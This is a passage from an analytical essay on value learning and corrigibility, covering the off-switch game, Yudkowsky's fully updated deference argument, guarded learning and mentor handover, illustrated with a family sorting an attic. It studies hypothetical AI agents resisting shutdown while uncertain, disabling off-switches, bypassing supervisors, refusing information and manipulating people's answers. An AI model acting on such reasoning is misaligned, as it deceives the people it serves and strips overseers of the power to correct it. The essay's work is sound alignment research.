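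Armstrong thinks human values are more like the football match. Researchers often describe a learning procedure as an imperfect way of finding a person's true reward function, and try to make it more accurate when it goes wrong. He would rather they asked whether the procedure is a good definition of human values. Since several definitions may be reasonable, choosing between them is itself a value judgement. He also points out that when values depend on accidents of experience, anyone who can arrange the accidents can manipulate the values. But an agent that ignored all such accidents would have too little to learn from.

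Others believe people already have values to discover. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* proposes that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, roughly its estimate of how rewarding things will be. These representations would exist before anyone asked about them. The post *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* argues that our brains model the world as if "our values" existed in it, and learn about them as they learn about other facts. A commenter objects with the example of escamoles, which he has never eaten. If he tries them, he will discover what they are like to eat, but it seems odd to say that he always liked them.

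In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one participant distinguishes narrow values, such as having a nice time or staying in control of one's AI systems, from ambitious ones about how the universe should be in the long run. Narrow values may well exist at the start, but people can reach consistent ambitious values only by reflection. Another participant asks why anyone should care about the outcome of that reflection unless they already hold the values that make it matter. The first replies that caring about one's own reflection is a narrow value.

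This division seems right to me, though even a small household matter like the attic can fall between the two. A family may have firm feelings about one box of letters and none about the rest. Asking them what to keep would then reveal an existing preference about the letters, but it would help create their preferences about everything else.

Armstrong sees a counterfactual learner as using one possible definition of human values, which should be judged by whether people would accept it on reflection. The definition is attractive when the agent has been running for an hour, but much less so for questions that arise only because the agent exists. For example, people without a household robot would never have had to decide whether it may read the letters it is sorting. Armstrong later described his aim as having an AI "construct values that are reasonable extensions of human values". To judge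 whether an extension is reasonable, an agent would presumably need to know what living people think of it, and a counterfactual learner has less and less reason to find out.

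## The off-switch game, where deferring is a way of learning

An assistance game has two players, a person and an AI system, who receive the same payoff. That payoff depends on what the real person working with the system values, not on what an imagined person would value. Only the person knows their values, so the system has to work them out from what the person says and does. Because the system learns and acts within a single plan, it can weigh asking a question against its other options.

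*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this to one decision. A robot is considering an act worth U to the person. It doesn't know U, but it has a probability for each possible value. It can act without asking, which scores U, switch itself off, which scores 0, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the act, for a score of U, or switches the robot off, for a score of 0.

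### What the person's decision is worth

Suppose the person knows what they want and acts on it. They allow the act if U is positive and press the switch if it is negative. A robot that waits therefore gets U or 0, whichever is higher, and expects E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that decides alone has to choose before it knows U, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, which means that

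E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's theorem about free evidence, because the person's decision reveals whether U is positive.

Suppose U is 2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts alone, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, the same as switching itself off. If it waits, the person allows the good act and stops the bad one, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2.

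The family's attic fits the same game if keeping the papers corresponds to switching off. Clearing the attic is 3 points worse than keeping them under v and 3.5 points better under w. At even odds, proposing to clear it is worth 1.5 points more than clearing it straight away, and this difference is the information incentive described earlier.

Like the Bayesian learner, the robot gains nothing by steering the answer, but this holds only if the person's preference stays fixed. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) notes that a proposal might change what the person wants, and that the robot might then have an incentive to change the person's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

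The result also requires the robot to model the person as making a choice. If it models them as a random event that stops it with a fixed probability, waiting gives it a weighted average of U and 0, which never exceeds the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this case to the indifferent agent. In contrast, their robot has a reason to repair a broken off-switch, because without a working one it expects 0 instead of 1.2.

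### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Like the Bayesian learner, the robot also gains less from asking as it becomes more certain. If the probability that the act is good rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.03. A participant in the discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* remarks that uncertainty about the utility function matters only while there is still information to gain.

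Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of this approach, thinks the problem begins well before the robot is certain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes the argument with an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely. No single outcome does well under all three. The AI believes that people know which function is correct and will pursue something close to it if left to themselves. It starts to act on the first function, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that the first function is wrong and the other two are equally likely.

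Some invented scores show why the AI might let people press the button. Suppose it would score 10 by pursuing the correct function and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, so a guess is worth 5 on average. A compromise would score 4 under either function, and people acting without the AI would score 6. Shutting down is then the best of these options, even though the AI thinks it could do better than people if it knew which function was correct.

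Arbital then adds another option, in which the AI avoids being shut down, studies people until it knows which function is correct, and pursues that one for a score of nearly 10. If the AI foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their game, where the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

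Designers might try to close off this option by making the AI believe that it can't learn the correct function by watching people, but then it would have no reason to defer. The AI defers because it expects people's behaviour to depend on the correct function, which would let it learn from that behaviour.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks what the colour is, hears "red", kills everybody and makes red paperclips. The AI asks before it acts and wants a true answer, but its question doesn't help people because it was unsure only about the colour, not about whether to make paperclips.

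The same thing can happen in the attic. An assistant that considers only v and w will ask whether to keep the papers or clear them out. If the family wants to keep the letters and throw away the rest, neither function is right, but the assistant will treat either answer as final.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied to the argument in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. His AI would start with a weak prior, which spreads probability widely over what people might want, and converge gradually. While it was unsure, it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. It could become certain of something terrible only if its prior gave no probability to anything better. If it learned people's preferences correctly, people would lose nothing when it stopped asking about them. Russell also treats continued observation like any other action, which the AI would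 have to propose unless the action was sure to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to state would leave the AI far from human values when it stops. An AI with a perfect rule would need no correction, but if the designers had left out one line of the rule, the AI would not let them add it later.

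Russell added that if the closest function the AI could learn were 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. This assumes that a small error in the function leads to only a small loss in the outcome the AI chooses. But a function could match the family's preferences about everything in the attic except one box of letters, and a thorough assistant following it would throw out that box.

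Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty gives an AI no reason to defer once the uncertainty has gone. How much this matters depends on what the AI has learned by then. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct. Russell's reply also covers only preferences, but a robot that knows exactly what a person values may still choose something disastrous because it lacks some fact that the person knows, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote.

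### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the act is good or bad. With the same payoffs as before, the robot that defers expects

0.6 × 2 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 3 × ε = 1.2 − 2.4ε

This falls to 0 at ε = 0.5, so the robot does better by deferring as long as the person is right more than half the time. The limit is this high because the robot's best alternative to deferring is also worth 0. For a more confident robot, deferring stops being worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

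| Robot's probability that the act is good | Expected score if it acts alone | Expected score if it defers to someone who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also describes the game with two probabilities, one that the person decides rationally and one that they prefer the act. The last row of the table matches Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof that a robot certain of what the person wants does best to defer only if the person is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off-switch.

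Only wrong refusals can make deferring worse than acting for a confident robot. If the person wrongly approves a bad act, the result is the same as if the robot had acted alone. At a probability of 0.9, the robot stops deferring to someone who refuses more than one good act in six, but it never does worse by deferring to someone whose only fault is approving too much. The robot therefore has more reason to bypass a nervous supervisor than a careless one.

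People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To model this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" person who allows an act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic the person is. As β approaches 0, the person becomes perfectly rational, and when β is very large, they allow any act about half the time. At β = 1, they would allow the good act in the example 88% of the time and the bad act 5% of the time, so deferring would be worth about 1.0.

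For a robot whose beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a formula for the gain from deferring:

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

π(U) is the probability that the person allows an act worth U, π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decision depends closely on U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it equally often but at random.

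Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but this can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy estimate of what the person wants. The loss was larger when the robot had many actions to choose from, and the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational person switch it off, and one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

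*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that uses machine learning to estimate a person's utilities from the preferences they communicate. When the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about those utilities. Uncertainty is not always enough, as the table shows for a robot that is 99% sure and a person who errs 2% of the time.

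### Ignoring the answer, and preferring not to hear it

A robot might doubt that it had understood people even if they never decided wrongly. In Neth's example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice approves exactly when the value is positive, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

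Now suppose that Alice's answer sometimes doesn't reflect what she wants, because the line is noisy or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. At any error rate above zero, Rob would also skip asking if he were confident enough.

Good's theorem still holds in this example, because a robot that defers gives up the freedom to ignore the answer. At an error rate of 2%, proposing the hotel and obeying Alice is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Rob therefore has no reason to avoid her answer or to follow it.

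Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule an answer that is probably a mistake, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right values in advance. If Rob defers only when it has a suitable prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. Yudkowsky's objection leads to the same difficulty without assuming that people send misleading signals.

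Neth also objects that the robot might not value learning. Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximises expected utility. Some people give extra weight to the worst possible results, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule for this, called risk-weighted expected utility. The rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent uses a weight lower than the probability itself, such as its square.

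A robot with this rule can refuse free information even when it is allowed to ignore the answer. Suppose it is 90% sure the act is good, with the same payoffs of 2 and −3, and its weights are squared probabilities. Acting without asking is worth −3 + 0.9² × 5 = 1.05. If it asked someone who is wrong 20% of the time, a "no" would lower its probability that the act is good to 69%, and by its rule it would then switch itself off.

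Before it asks, the robot can work out that asking gives it a 72% chance of ending up with 2, a 26% chance of 0 and a 2% chance of −3. The rule values this prospect at −3 + 0.98² × 3 + 0.72² × 2 = 0.92, less than the 1.05 it assigns to acting without asking, so the robot doesn't ask. It can predict that a "no" would make it give up an act that is still probably good, and by its present standard it does better not to hear one. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would have gone ahead despite the "no", so asking would not have made its prospects worse.

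Neth reports similar refusals from agents that use ranges of probabilities, and from agents that doubt they will update their beliefs correctly. A capable AI would have good reason for that doubt, because exact updating is too hard to compute in general and any physical mechanism can fail. However small the doubt, there is some situation in which the agent should refuse free information.

Neth's examples show that uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, but they don't show how often a real system would refuse to ask. Such failures might be very rare, and designers could avoid building agents with unusual attitudes to risk. Neth answers that many people have these attitudes and may want an AI that shares them, and that a single failure to defer could be irreversible. He also sees no good reason to think that failures would be rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they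 want.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the person is rational and that asking them doesn't lower the score. In its main example, an AI is about to run code that deletes some files. The person knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code doesn't run, the score is 0.

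| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, a person with the old system should refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average, and a person with the new system should agree, because it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1. If the AI instead runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. This is the best plan available, so an AI that perfectly shares the person's goals sometimes acts without asking.

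Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if the person already knows everything relevant that it has observed. If the AI knows everything relevant that the person has observed, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, the AI can defer less when the person is better informed. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI asks every time and the average score is 1. If the person sees the full number, the AI asks about only one of the two kinds of code and the average rises to 4/3.

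This happens because a question also carries information. If the AI asks about only one kind of code, the person knows which kind it is when the AI asks. Using the full version number, they can then stop the one combination that scores −5 and allow the rest. If the AI always asked, the person could not learn the kind of code from the fact that it asked.

Letting the AI send messages doesn't reliably make it defer either. If it can report everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person. But Garber and colleagues construct games where the AI has a limited set of messages, and adding one more message takes it from always asking to almost never asking. They don't claim that such games are common.

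Whether this counts as a failure is debatable, since the AI bypasses the person only when that raises the score the two share. Garber and colleagues reply that the score may not capture everything the person cares about. In that case, an AI could bypass someone to raise a score that leaves out what they would have objected to.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a clear failure. A warehouse robot plans to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall, but the operator can't see this. By her priorities, the act is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't. She therefore expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking lowers the score by 100,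 and the robot expects to gain nothing from it, so it goes ahead with the dangerous act without asking.

The robot shares the operator's goals and knows that the act is dangerous, but it stays silent because she wouldn't take its question as a warning. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it when it asked. The robot thinks it only 50% likely that she has the priorities described, but when there is a hazard, asking would still be worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 to it.

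Tong finds that the failure can correct itself if the operator and the robot work together repeatedly. The operator may learn from accidents and near misses that the robot's proposals are riskier than she thought. The robot can also ask a question it knows she will ignore this time, because asking makes her more suspicious in the next round. Neither helps if the first accident does the serious harm.

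*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the robot a different reason to defer. It treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game in which the person sends an explicit shutdown instruction along with their preferences. The robot should neither block nor provoke the instruction, and preferences about outcomes and preferences about shutdown should be independent of each other.

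In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. The off-switch game is the special case in which the person always checks and can only allow the action or stop it. The AI defers because of the rewards it has learned to expect from asking, and it need not be uncertain about what the person wants. It could therefore keep asking after learning their preferences, but only where its rewards made asking worthwhile.

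## Giving the agent a separate reason to ask

In the oversight game, an AI asks because asking earns it a reward. Designers who have made an agent safe from manipulation could similarly add an incentive to learn. Armstrong suggests this in his 2015 paper, where he says it may be wise to build an agent that actively looks for its values, at least at the start. As with the indifferent agent, designers could estimate the effect of the added incentive and adjust its strength, whereas in an ordinary value learner it would be hard to distinguish from the other motives.

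He also warns that such an agent will sometimes avoid learning. It may stay away from a person it expects to contradict the people it has already heard, because that would undo some of what it has learned.

Whether this happens depends on the form of the bonus. Suppose the assistant has talked to one sister about the attic and is at p = 0.9. Hearing an aunt's opinion would leave it certain of v with probability 0.8 and evenly split otherwise, which raises its expected score from 0.85 to 0.9. Now suppose the assistant also gets a bonus of 0.5, but only if it ends up at least 90% sure of one function. It already qualifies, and listening to the aunt would give it a one in five chance of losing the bonus. The assistant therefore avoids her, because the expected loss of 0.1 is larger than the 0.05 gain in score.

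A bonus that rises steadily with confidence, from 0 at even odds to 0.5 at certainty, would not have this effect. The assistant would have a bonus of 0.4 before hearing the aunt and would expect 0.4 afterwards. Such a bonus is a convex function of p, so Good's argument for free information still applies when designers add it to the score. Armstrong's claim that a wish to learn leads "inevitably" to fear of some lessons therefore seems too strong for a Bayesian learner.

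His warning does hold for an agent whose values follow what people say. An assistant that gives equal weight to every opinion it has heard is certain once the sister says "keep". If it knows the aunt will say "clear", it also knows her answer will leave it evenly split, so any bonus for confidence gives it a reason not to ask her.

### Levelling the two best outcomes

Armstrong considers a different compromise in *Learning values versus indifference*. An ordinary value learner has an incentive to hear "clear" because its best score is 3 under w and only 1 under v. A fixed compensation could make the two best scores equal. For the attic, designers would subtract 2 from every score under w.

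| What the assistant does | Original score | Score after levelling |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the attic without asking | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Asks honestly | 2 | 1 |
| Forces the answer "clear" | 3 | 1 |
| Forces the answer "keep" | 1 | 1 |

The information incentive is still 1.5, and the assistant no longer prefers one answer to the other. But it doesn't need a true answer either, so it becomes certain in whichever way lowers its score least. If a fair conversation lowers the score by 0.1 and a leading question lowers it by 0.01, it asks the leading question. Judged by the original scores and its starting odds, the outcome is then worth 0.5 instead of 2.

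In the gridworld of Armstrong and colleagues, levelling helps in one case and does harm in another. The best prize is 10 for a banker and 1 for a doctor, so levelling subtracts 9 from the banker function. Before levelling, the agent took the money without asking when both parents would say "doctor". After levelling, taking the money is worth 0.4 to the agent and asking the father is worth 0.7, so it asks and gets the right career. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent visited the mother before levelling. After levelling, it asks the father because he is nearer, and its true score, judged by the mother's answer, falls from 9.5 to −0.3.

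Levelling can't be a full cure, because of another result in the same paper. Armstrong and colleagues consider ways of replacing reward functions that preserve mixtures, so that an even mixture of two functions becomes an even mixture of their replacements. They show that a reversible replacement of this kind never changes whether a learning process is riggable. Subtracting a constant from one of two functions is such a replacement. After levelling, the leading question still determines which function the assistant ends up with, and the two functions are equally attractive only while their best scores stay equal.

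Those scores can easily change. Suppose the assistant discovers that the only available van is small, so it can clear only half the attic. The best score under w falls from 3 to 1.25, or −0.75 after levelling, while the best score under v is still 1. The assistant now gains by forcing the answer "keep". It can also make the scores unequal itself. Suppose it could raise the best score under w to 4 by finding a lodger for the empty room, with 0.1 deducted for doing so. Finding the lodger and then forcing the answer "clear" would be worth 1.9 after levelling.

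The offset would therefore have to depend on what the assistant can still achieve under each function. Suppose designers recompute it after every action, so that the best remaining score is always 1 under both. If the assistant clears the attic without asking, the best score it can still reach under v drops from 1 to −2, and the offset rises by 3 to compensate. The assistant then scores 1, the same as if it had asked first, so it has lost its reason to ask, much like the indifferent agent.

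Armstrong reports that levelling "seems to have a lot of problems" and that he could not get it to work. He doesn't list the problems, but this dilemma may be one of them: a fixed offset still allows some manipulation, and an offset that follows everything the agent does removes the value of asking.

In the discussion under the post, a commenter asks why designers can't normalise the rewards instead, by rescaling each function so that the best plan scores 1 and the worst scores 0. In the attic, keeping the papers would score 1 under v and 0 under w, and clearing them out would score 0 under v and 1 under w. At even odds, the assistant would expect 0.5 without asking and 1 with any answer that settled the matter. After talking to Armstrong, the commenter identified a problem with this. The agent maximises the utility it can expect from its present situation, which depends on what has already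 happened, so the small van would unbalance the normalised scores as well. Designers can't solve this by rescaling in every new situation, because once the attic is empty, the best and worst remaining scores under each function are equal, leaving no range to rescale.

Unlike subtracting a constant, normalising also discards how much is at stake. Suppose losing wanted papers scores −20 instead of −2. At p = 0.25, an assistant that cannot ask should keep the papers, because clearing them out has an expected score of −2.75. After normalising, the loss counts for no more than it did at −2, so the assistant clears the attic.

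### Guarded and stratified learning

Armstrong's 2016 post *Learning desiderata* sets three goals for a value learner: it should want to learn, its learning should be unbiased, and it should not harm the world while learning. Armstrong rates several designs against these goals.

| Design | Wants to learn | Unbiased | Learns safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional value learning | Yes | No | No |
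| Indifference | No | No | Yes, with doubts |
| Factoring out, another of Armstrong's ideas | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably, with doubts |
| Guarded learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| A boxed oracle that learns what people would value in a world without it | Apparently | Apparently | Apparently |

The doubts are about the imagined alternatives that indifference and factoring out depend on. Armstrong considers this oracle, a system that only answers questions, safe because it is boxed (cut off from acting on the world) and unbiased because its conduct cannot affect what people would have valued without it. The oracle is little help to a household that wants its attic sorted, because its safety depends on someone else doing the sorting.

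*Guarded learning* describes the fourth design in the table. The agent keeps its wish to know which values are correct, but its score includes a correction for biased learning. Let U be its present mixture of utility functions, U′ the average mixture it expects to have after its next action, and π the plan it will then follow. The correction is

E(U | π) − E(U′ | π)

The formula is the score of the agent's later behaviour under its current values, minus the score of that behaviour under the values it expects to have on average. If an action leaves the average unchanged, the two terms cancel.

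This works well on the papers. An honest question leaves the average at half v and half w, so it is still worth 2. A question that always gets the answer "clear" leads to a score of 3 under w, but clearing the attic is worth only 0.5 on the present mixture. The correction is −2.5, so the total is 0.5, the same as clearing the attic without asking. Armstrong proves that an agent never gains by forcing its values to a single known result.

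He considered forbidding biased actions but thought this might be far too restrictive. An action that gives one answer a 51% chance instead of 50% still teaches the agent a great deal. The correction allows such small departures. If the assistant will treat any answer as final and can choose how often it hears "clear", it does best by hearing it about 52% of the time, which gains it only 0.002 over an even chance. Raising the figure to 75% lowers the value of the question from 2 to about 1.66.

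But a coin toss also leaves the average unchanged, so the guarded assistant has no reason to prefer asking an honest question over tossing a coin. Armstrong saw this flaw. He expects the agent not to build a subagent free to bias its learning, because the correction would count against that, but he says an evenly split agent would certainly build one that forced its values one way or the other at random.

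The same gap remains in a later suggestion by Armstrong and colleagues, that designers can make a process unriggable by algebra.

A commenter on *Learning values versus indifference* describes another possible compromise, an approach of Everitt's that the commenter admits to understanding very incompletely. Programmers would specify the initial probabilities of the values, so that the agent's plans couldn't affect them. They would also forbid any action that stopped the agent's feedback from being an unbiased estimate of those values. This rules out both the leading question and the coin toss, which estimates nothing. But someone has to work out which actions bias the feedback. If every order of questions affects the answers, as in the 1950 survey about journalists, a strict ban may leave the agent unable to ask anything.

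Armstrong also tried moving the wish to learn into an imagined version of the agent. In September 2016, *Stratified learning and action* proposed that an agent act on the values it would have calculated if it had been an obsessive learner with no other purpose. The real agent could then act without any conflict between learning and acting. In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable agents*, he says that a post on counterfactuals replaces the one on stratified learning, so the counterfactual learner is the later version of this idea. Even if the imagined learner is obsessive, the real agent asks people only while their answers are good evidence of what that learner would have found.

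### What a bonus pays for

The coin toss also matters for simpler remedies, such as a bonus for learning. Designers might reward the assistant for becoming certain, for asking questions, or for gaining information about what the family wanted before anybody asked. These bonuses encourage different behaviour. The table gives the amount of each that an evenly split assistant can expect, with information measured in bits (the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit). In the first column, the assistant treats any answer it gets as settling its values.

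| What the assistant does | Certainty gained | Questions asked | Information about the family's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a fair question | Full | 1 | 1 bit |
| Asks in a tone that makes half of those who want their papers say "clear" | Full | 1 | 0.31 bits |
| Asks a question that always gets the answer "clear" | Full | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin and adopts the result | Full | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats a fair question after the answer | None | 1 | 0 |

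A bonus for certainty rewards answers that the agent makes up itself. The robot in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn’t enough* that rewires people to give random answers would earn the full bonus. Such a bonus makes the problem with levelling worse, because it adds a reward for the kind of certainty the agent was already willing to produce itself.

Rewarding the assistant for each question gives it a reason to ask pointless ones. If a question earns 0.02 and lowers the score by 0.01, the assistant gains 0.01 each time it asks, even if it repeats questions about the same envelopes in the attic. Designers might reward only questions that get a correct reply, but the assistant could then gain by supplying the answer itself. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that has a reason to tell a user a secret password while supposedly asking for it, because it earns a reward when the user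 types the password correctly.

A bonus for information about the family's original wishes avoids both problems. The assistant gets nothing for repeating a question, and it gets three times as much for a fair question as for the slanted one. The bonus can also make a Bayesian assistant ask when it would otherwise be too confident to do so. At p = 0.05, the answer was worth 0.15 to the assistant and asking lowered the score by 0.2, so it cleared the attic without asking. The answer would provide about 0.29 bits, so a bonus of 0.2 per bit adds 0.057, just enough to make it ask.

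Research on learning reward functions has used questions to learn a fact that the answer is evidence for. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on a method that treats the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about the true one, since the designer may have left something out. The paper adds a step in which the system chooses the set of reward functions the designer can pick from. This only makes sense if there is a true function to infer. A family with no view about its attic doesn't have one, and the system's choice of options may then influence the view the family forms.

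The information bonus doesn't give the agent a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose designers add the bonus to the indifferent assistant, and a van is cheaper today but a phone call is cheaper on Friday. The assistant clears the attic today, phones on Friday and collects the bonus for an answer it can no longer use. The Bayesian learner would ask first, but only because the answer would help it decide how to clear the attic, and it would do so without the bonus.

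The bonus also rewards intrusive ways of learning what people want. At 0.2 per bit, the assistant will give up at most 0.2 of its other scores to settle a yes-or-no question, the kind of estimate Armstrong had in mind. But this limits only harms that lower those other scores. If neither v nor w includes privacy, the assistant loses no points by reading the family's letters. This was part of Armstrong's worry, in *Proper value learning through indifference*, about agents that strongly want better values.

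### Rules that leave the agent no choice

Designers can instead decide when the agent learns. A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggests that the agent choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only after seeing the result. The commenter notes that an early method for training agents on human preferences seems to work this way, and that such an agent might be safe even if its learning process were biased.

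Armstrong replies in the same discussion that the current estimate depends on the agent's own earlier actions. Both points can be true, because this agent, like others that ignore future changes to their reward function, has no motive to steer its updates but can still distort them by accident.

A fixed schedule guarantees that the assistant asks, even if it has no wish to learn. But an assistant that has to consult the family every Friday can still empty the attic on Thursday. An indifferent assistant would do so if the van were cheaper that day, and one that protects its present values might do so to avoid asking the family first.

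Requiring the assistant to ask before every irreversible act ensures that the question comes first. For the Bayesian assistant at p = 0.05, the rule lowers the expected score by 0.05, by the assistant's own figures. But it saves the papers of the one family in twenty that wanted them, and it protects against mistakes in those figures. If the correct score for losing wanted papers is −20, the rule raises the expected score by 0.85.

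The rule doesn't restrict how the agent asks. An ordinary value learner still gains 1 by wording the question so that the family says "clear". Adding a compensation term would remove this gain, but the result then depends on a detail of the rule. If the evenly split indifferent assistant may clear the attic after any reply from the family, it asks, because it expects 0.5 with a reply. Without one, it has to keep the papers, which is worth 0.25 by its present values. It has no preference between the replies, since the compensation is the same for both.

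Now suppose that only the reply "clear" gives the assistant permission. After "keep", even an assistant with its old values would have to leave the papers alone, so the compensation brings the expected score only to 0.25, compared with 0.5 after "clear". An honest question is therefore worth 0.375 and a leading one 0.5, so the agent again has an incentive to manipulate the answer, even though requiring permission sounds like the safer rule.

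Designers could write the question themselves so that the agent can't slant the wording. But a fixed question like "May we clear the attic?" gives the family no good way to say that only the letters matter. The agent would also still choose when to ask and whom, unless the rule covered that too. Someone also has to define "irreversible". If an assistant moves the papers to a damp cellar, it could move them back the next day, but if they stay there until spring, nobody will be able to read them.

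### Handing the decision to a mentor

Some of these difficulties disappear if the agent hands over the decision instead of asking a question. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reinforcement learner that can let a mentor choose its next action. The mentor may be a person or a policy that designers know to be safe.

The agent considers a large set of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, and finds the plan with the highest score. Cohen and Hutter call that plan's score the pessimistic value.

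The agent also learns to predict the mentor. To decide whether to hand over to the mentor, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the expected reward if that mentor acted in that world. It hands over if that reward exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero. The more reward the mentor might get compared with the agent's own cautious plan, the more often the agent hands over.

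Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. Designers don't have to describe the event or even recognise it when it happens. With the terms of their bound combined, the probability of a failure is at most

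(1 − β) / q

where q is the agent's initial probability for a world-model that matches the true one until the event happens, and then gives zero reward forever. If q is 0.001, a guarantee of 99% needs β = 0.99999. A long period in which the mentor does all the acting could help by giving the agent better starting beliefs.

The attic example shows how the proof works. As long as nobody has thrown out any papers, the assistant has no evidence against the model in which throwing them out ends all reward. If β is high enough to include this model, clearing the attic has a pessimistic value of zero. The assistant then does something else, or hands over if all its plans have a pessimistic value of zero. Once a family member has thrown out a box of papers, throwing out papers is no longer unprecedented. Narrower events, such as throwing out the grandparents' letters, are still unprecedented, but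 the assistant may need a higher β to avoid each of them.

This caution also limits manipulation. Cohen and Hutter show that, with the same high probability, the agent will never find it useful, judging by its pessimistic value, to cause an unprecedented event. It would therefore gain nothing from a trick that nobody has ever played on the mentor. The result does not protect the mentor from tricks that have been played before.

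Unlike the value learners in the earlier cases, this agent gets its reward from the environment and never asks what the reward should have been. It hands control to the mentor to earn more reward or avoid disaster, so if the reward leaves out something the family wants, the agent can stop consulting the mentor without ever having learned it. Cohen and Hutter give a small example in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. That is an improvement if the reward is complete, but if the mentor had a reason for choosing tails that the reward doesn't include, the agent won't discover it.

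The results also depend on the strong assumption that the agent's set of models includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The calculations are intractable unless that set is very simple, though Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the same properties. The results about performance and handing over describe only what happens eventually. No limit on the reward lost along the way can hold in general, because some environments contain traps that an agent can't escape.

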